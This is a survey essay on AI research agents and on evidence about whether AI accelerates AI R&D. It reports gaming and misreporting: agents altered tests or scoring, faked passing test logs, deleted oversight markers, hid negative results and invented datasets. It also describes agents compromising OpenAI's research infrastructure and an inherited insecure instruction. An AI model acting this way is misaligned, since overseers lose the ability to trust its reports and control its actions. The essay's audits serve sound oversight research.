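| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

ScholarPeer's rating rose by 2.4 points and the independent rating by 0.1. After the first round, more papers passed the Stanford reviewer's threshold. The second round raised only the score the system was optimising, and the number of papers the Stanford reviewer would accept fell slightly, by two.

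Based on the acceptance rates reported by Nam and colleagues, the Stanford reviewer would accept 94 of the 107 original papers and 62 of ScientistTwo's 86. The AI papers had slightly higher average ratings than the originals from two of the conferences, where the originals were ordinary accepted papers. The third set of originals, which the conference had singled out as "spotlights", averaged 6.1, compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo's versions. Nine human reviewers read 33 of the AI papers and rated them as highly as the originals overall. They preferred the AI papers' experiments and, very slightly, the originals' methods.

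The team also audited whether the papers accurately described what the system had done. At first, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. After the team added agents to correct these faults, the audit found none. But ScientistTwo chooses its best idea by performance on the full benchmark and then reports that same performance, so part of the gain may be luck. The audit didn't cover this problem.

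### The Agentic Scientist and its human partners

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) are less confident about full autonomy. They write that autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and search short-sightedly, keeping whatever raises the score at the next step. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which agents began with varied ideas but ended up adjusting settings and combining models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

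Sakana's team therefore built its new system to work with people as well as alone. For a paper on Error Diffusion, an unusual way of training neural networks, people chose the topic and wrote the rules for a valid solution. One rule banned any hidden use of backpropagation, the standard method that Error Diffusion is meant to replace. The system devised a way to extend Error Diffusion from two categories to many. The extended version reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on a harder set of small photographs. People moved the code to robot-control and game environments, where the system adapted it further.

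Before submission, people inserted text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%. These figures understate their contribution because some short edits corrected false claims, such as changing "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with". They also removed citations that didn't support the text and added the missing reference to the original work on Error Diffusion. The artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted the paper as a talk, with one reviewer strongly in favour, one weakly in favour and one weakly against.

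Working alone, the system improved a method that turns documents into small sets of extra weights for a language model. In the test, the model must recall one of up to four numbers hidden in a long text. Redesigning the network or changing its training left accuracy at or below 51.7%. Using the question to select the relevant part of the document raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98.0%. This is a real finding about why the earlier method failed, but the system started from that method's paper and code, and the test is artificial.

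In another project, the system had to improve a procedure for training a language model on mathematics. In two of three runs with one combination of model and coding tool, the agent instead changed the test to score a majority vote over several answers rather than a single answer. This raised accuracy without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubric detected the change, because nobody had written a rule against it. Lange and colleagues found it by inspecting the programs themselves.

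### Robin and Kosmos

In the Robin project, people named the diseases and ran the laboratory experiments, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*. The main target was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of permanent sight loss. Robin read the literature and proposed treating the disease by helping the cells that support the retina engulf more waste. It suggested existing drugs that might do this, analysed the results and used them to propose the next round of tests. Of the drugs tested, ripasudil had the strongest effect.

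*Robin* (2025) acknowledges that other researchers had already suggested this class of drug for the wet form of the disease. The new idea was to use it in the dry form, for its effect on waste removal. Robin's builders told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by a Go program. Ghareeb's *Robin* (2026), which announces the study's publication in *Nature*, adds that the team confirmed results in primary human retinal cells. It also describes a second candidate, an experimental drug called KL001, which Robin proposed would act through the cells' daily rhythm. Greater waste removal in a dish does not show that a drug would improve eyesight, and Nature Asia reports that any treatment would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

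Kosmos works on existing data. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which agents read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. A shared record of findings, which the team calls a world model, keeps the agents working towards the same goal. The team reports seven discoveries. Three reproduce results that other researchers had already obtained but Kosmos did not look up, and the team describes the other four as new.

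In one of the reproductions, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 chemicals matched those in the human analysis. Kosmos also concluded that the cells weren't making new building blocks, but the data couldn't establish this because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production.

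Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found support for 79.4% of them. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for claims about the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations, which combined the two. Interpretations are usually the point of a report, and errors in earlier findings can make them wrong too. If a conclusion needs two correct data findings and one correct interpretation, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 42% of the time (0.855² × 0.579). Collaborators estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months, but this doesn't subtract the time needed to find the false statements.

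### Audits of the research process

A finished paper may not show how its authors reached the result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) audited Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist in *The more you automate, the less you see*. They invented a problem so that neither system could rely on remembered results. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

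- Asked to choose four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory picked from the first four listed over 80% of the time. The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty levels until the list included the best existing scores, and then it favoured easy benchmarks.
- Neither system trained on the test data. But both sometimes invented datasets or used only part of the data they had, without saying so in the paper.
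- Neither seemed to pick a measure of success in order to flatter its results, though The AI Scientist often replaced the measure it had been told to use.
- Both favoured results that did well on the test data when choosing what to report.

To establish the last point, the auditors gave each system five candidate results, then reversed the candidates' ranking by test score without changing the training or validation scores. A system that selected fairly would not have changed its choice. Choosing by test score exaggerates success even if every candidate is equally good. If each score has a random error of two percentage points, the highest-scoring of five such candidates will overstate its true accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

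Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 53.7% of the time when given only the papers, little better than chance, and 81.5% when also given the code and logs. Few outsiders could run this check on other systems. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the 24 also reported some method of checking that their results were new.

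*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined 100 research tasks, describes agents that correctly recognised problems such as a broken baseline but carried on without addressing them. Others hid negative results, and one copied the answers from a task's instruction file without reading the training data.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions from two existing papers, and an author of each paper judged the results. The agents came up with hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas and ran hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They produced minor findings of interest but answered neither question, partly because they committed to unpromising approaches too soon.

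### Whether agents revise their beliefs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly involve following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form hypotheses, such as when identifying the metals in a solution by adding chemicals or working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The team paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. The best combinations scored almost perfectly on some guided procedures, but none reached 60% on the broadest chemical-identification tasks.

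To find out what drove success, the researchers first measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions. They assumed that model j answers question i correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

where θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a_i is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 73%. A second statistical model then predicted success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance it explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

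These shares depend on what the researchers varied. Both scaffolds were simple loops that called tools and read the results, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about more elaborate scaffolds, such as Co-Scientist's tournament. But Lange and colleagues report a similar pattern across 70 projects, where the choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding tool.

The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' reasoning, and on a sample its labels matched human ones 95.7% of the time. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. Some of this is harmless, since a run whose first hypothesis is right needs no revision, and agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks. But they still ignored it in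 60% of runs on tasks that depended on hypotheses. On those tasks, showing an agent the first steps of a successful run didn't help, and it improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix this and that developers need to train models to reason differently. Two other studies suggest that scaffolds can help more than that conclusion implies. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. When a protocol required the agent to link every change of belief to a piece of evidence, the agent reversed some of its beliefs in every task. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents maintained several competing causal models and revised them after experiments. Their explanations and predictions were better than those of the baseline agents in three domains.

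### The case against autonomous natural science

Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems are useful assistants but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can verify results quickly and exactly. Their main example is the search for solid materials that can carry charge in batteries.

Their first objection is that people choose the problem before the system starts, and that AI draws them towards goals that are easy to measure. A system can search for materials that conduct well, but the main obstacle may be manufacturing or how the material behaves where it meets the electrode. Second, published papers omit practical knowledge, such as which recipes fail in an ordinary laboratory and which materials several groups have quietly abandoned. Third, models converge on similar hypotheses. Fourth, benchmarks mostly reward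 single predictions, while progress depends on slow physical tests. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. By the time the work was published, other researchers had independently made 736 of them.

The objection about choosing problems fits the five systems well. Only The AI Scientist picked its own research questions, and it did so within a workshop's theme. Robin needed experts to tune its data-analysis prompts, as one would expect if practical knowledge is missing from the training text. But the claim that current agents cannot feed physical results back into the models behind their predictions is too strong. Robin used laboratory data to choose its next drugs, and the Chalmers yeast system formed a new hypothesis from its own measurements.

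The builders of these systems disagree about how long these limits will last. Yamada and colleagues expect better models to remove many of them, and note that newer models write papers that score higher. Those scores are weak evidence of better science, because they come from the automated reviewer that would accept half of all rejected papers. Bisht and colleagues reply that training on more published successes can't teach a model what failed experiments would. Nam and colleagues call ScientistTwo "an autonomous scientific pioneer", but concede that it has not yet produced fundamentally new theories. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist, by contrast, say a scientist would always be in the loop, which is close to what Bisht and colleagues recommend.

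Human scientists are also biased and often wrong, but Bisht and colleagues argue that science corrects individuals through replication and criticism, and that consulting more AI systems won't do the same if they all reason in similar ways. They propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which a system could do automatically. Readers could then see how many attempts it took to get each reported success, and developers could train models on the failures.

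## Can AI research agents speed up the making of better models?

When an AI scientist studies how to build language models, a good result can go into the next version of the system, which may then do better research. A successful experiment on yeast doesn't make the AI scientist that ran it a better researcher. A system that studies language models might improve only once, or it might keep improving, with each round taking as much effort as the last. Progress would speed up by itself only if each improvement also made the next one quicker to find.

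*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out what evidence such claims need. It uses "improver" to mean the part of a system that proposes changes.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A higher score on tasks that played no part in development, from a grader with different weaknesses | The system has adapted to its own test |
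| It improves round after round | A score for every round on the same separate tasks | One early gain accounts for the whole rise |
| The loop works reliably | At least two complete runs from the same start | One lucky run |
| The improver has become better | A swap test | The later improver had a better system to work on |
| The improver's gains keep growing | Repeated swap tests, with total costs | A few quick rounds, or more spending |

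In a swap test, researchers give an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems they produce. Suppose an early improver raises a coding agent's score from 20% to 40%, and a later one raises it from 40% to 50%. These figures don't show which improver is better, because the later one had a harder starting point. If the later improver can take the original agent from 20% to 50% in the same number of attempts, it is better, at least at that task.

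### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Practical systems have given up on such proofs, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, and test their changes instead. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025. It works like this:

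1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. The parent's logs from failed coding tasks go to a model, which suggests an improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.
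5. The cycle repeats, 80 times in the main experiments.

The system keeps weaker agents, which lets it return to a change that only becomes useful later. The score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The gains came from changes to the scaffold, such as better editing tools and trying several solutions before choosing one. Some of these changes also helped when the team used a different model in the same scaffold. The design assumes that an agent better at fixing other people's software will also be better at improving itself, which is plausible but needs testing.

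Later systems make more of the self-improvement process editable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Huxley Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the estimated long-term success of its descendants, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, a meta-agent can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements.

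### When the agents gamed their own tests

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a fake log saying that it had run its tests and passed. The log then became part of its prompt, so the agent continued as if its code worked. The team asked the system to reduce such false reports and used special markers in the logs to distinguish real tool use from invented ones. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, against its instructions. The team found this by inspecting the agent's archived code.

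A harmful instruction can also pass from one generation of agents to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents a contaminated benchmark. Some of its tasks used self-signed certificates, which don't provide the usual proof that a program has connected to the right server. The meta-agent added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

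### Do studies test the recursion?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 90% tested the final system on something beyond its development tasks, but only 60% used tasks that had not been used to choose changes. 22% ran the whole self-improvement loop at least twice and tested the results. When a person independently coded a random sample of the studies, the last two figures were 45% and 14%.

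Twenty-six of the studies claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of these reported a related comparison. Only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead compared a full run with one in which the improver was fixed. The full run did better, which suggests that letting the improver change helped, but this comparison doesn't separately measure how good the final improver was.

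A fair test also has to control for computation. If a self-rewriting system tries 80 versions of itself, the original agent should get the same amount of computation, perhaps for extra attempts at each task. Otherwise the self-rewriting system's advantage may come from more search, as with the agents that tackled famous mathematical problems.

These figures mean that most of the literature provides more evidence on whether a loop can produce a good agent than on whether it produces better and better improvers. They describe what studies reported, so they don't show that the untested claims are false.

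### The danger of using one benchmark for every decision

Each time a system uses a benchmark score to accept or reject a change, it gains a little information about that benchmark's answers. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and a program submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees only their scores. About 47 sheets will score above 50%, averaging about 53%. If the program keeps those sheets and answers each question by majority vote among them, it will get about 66% on this test but still about 50% on new questions.

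A self-modifying agent makes more sensible changes than random guesses, and overfitting may be a smaller problem in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for data-analysis competitions, that found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. They also cite a method, REUSE, that limits the risk of accepting a change that doesn't help. In the REUSE experiments, the share of false acceptances was as high as 20.7% with existing methods and zero with REUSE.

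New test questions don't help if the same faulty grader marks the answers, and a test may also measure the wrong thing. In one robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed its target task.

### What OpenAI measured

At the leading AI companies, agents work alongside hundreds of researchers on new models, and people decide which results to use. OpenAI published two reports on this work in 2026. *Research acceleration*, from September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

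The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top users reached $23,000.

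The success counts in the September report depend on the judgement of an AI agent, which classified the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed during the year, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement on a fixed set of tasks. The figures understate the progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid the kinds of task that agents fail.

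People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. OpenAI also reported record numbers of experiments per researcher, but its computing power had grown too. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't match these measures.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

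The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that each researcher gets twice as much done.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

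METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, AI would supply about 0.7 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

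Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI and counts extra research compute as a separate cause. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company has a strong reason to buy more when its researchers become more productive. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to credit AI with the effects of the extra compute, since AI may be the reason the company bought it.

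Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether AI research agents speed up the making of better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

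The question has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private estimate was just below a doubling (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, a securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026). In an amended S-1 of November 10, the company said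 it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Why other measures disagree

Counting code gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, even though researchers do much besides coding (Kwa, 2026). The result depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and agents can easily write long-winded code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

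Work can also get faster without becoming more valuable. A survey by METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value because people with AI tools often take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. If a researcher makes 20 charts in the time that two used to take, they are making charts ten times faster, but the project may need only two.

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems by comparing similar tasks with and without AI. In METR's trial of early 2025, AI made experienced software developers 19% slower. METR (2026) tried to update this result, but the follow-up was unreliable because lower pay affected who took part and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't record their time accurately. METR believes that developers now gain more from AI than in early 2025, but the follow-up is very weak evidence of how much.

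### How the models did on real research work

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the best models met 65% of the criteria on average, which still counted as failing. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

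*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre.

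The 17-point difference between two models with similar index scores is a reason for caution about METR's estimate, which relies on a similar index. Progress on well-specified tasks could double without models getting equally better at choosing or interpreting experiments. But Epoch's tasks are one organisation's work, and only part of that work resembles building models.

Epoch's InnovationEval is closer to model-building. It asks agents to discover a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The human method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best agents achieved 15% of its gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The comparison is demanding, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked, and most human ideas don't.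 Still, the result shows a large gap between running experiments and inventing a successful method.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents make half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days instead of 50. The other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and is 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

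1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Even if agents did their half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. The half that they don't speed up, which used to be 50% of the time, is now 91% of it.

This sum assumes that the work stays the same and that nobody can do the two halves at once. Researchers with cheap code can change how they work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that allows for such substitution:

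progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this formula, ten times as much effective labour with the same computing power makes progress 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times faster. More labour always helps, but each addition helps less unless computing power grows too.

Safety measures can also slow research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security, and some restrictions continued afterwards.

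### What has an exact check and what needs judgement

OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases. Each phase includes some work that a program can check and some that it can't.

| Phase | What a program or measurement can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What earlier projects cost and gained | Which problem to work on and when to give up |
| Design | Whether a plan fits the available budget | Whether the idea is worth testing |
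| Build | Whether code passes its tests and how fast it runs | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Run | Crashes, hardware use and prediction error | Whether an odd result justifies stopping a run |
| Analyse | Calculations and repeated measurements | Why a method worked and whether it will work in a larger model |
| Communicate | Whether figures match the records | Which findings matter and what remains uncertain |

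Measurements may eventually show that a training method is better, but a change that helps a small model might do nothing for a large one, and finding out could take weeks of computing. Someone has to choose which changes to test on a large model. OpenAI's agents increased their work in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what they wrote.

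### Will the gains compound?

Progress accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first round of research takes 12 months, and each round makes the next round's work 1.3 times faster. If each improvement requires 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second round takes 12 × 1.2/1.3 ≈ 11 months, and later rounds keep getting shorter. If each requires 1.5 times as much work, the second round takes nearly 14 months, and later rounds keep getting longer.

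Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

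One argument against compounding comes from smaller systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang observe that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on benchmarks made by people. This is weaker evidence about a large company, where researchers keep adding new tests, data and computing power. The stronger objection is that agents have improved most at work with clear measures of success. As they speed up that work, a larger share of research time goes to choosing and interpreting experiments. Compounding would then require agents to improve at these tasks too, and Epoch's results suggest that they still fall short.

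A doubling over one year could be either a one-time gain from introducing capable agents or the start of continued acceleration. A company could tell these apart by giving successive models the same research projects, staff and computing budget, then comparing the resulting models. The scores of ordinary model releases can't replace this experiment, because staff, computing budget and research agents all change between releases.
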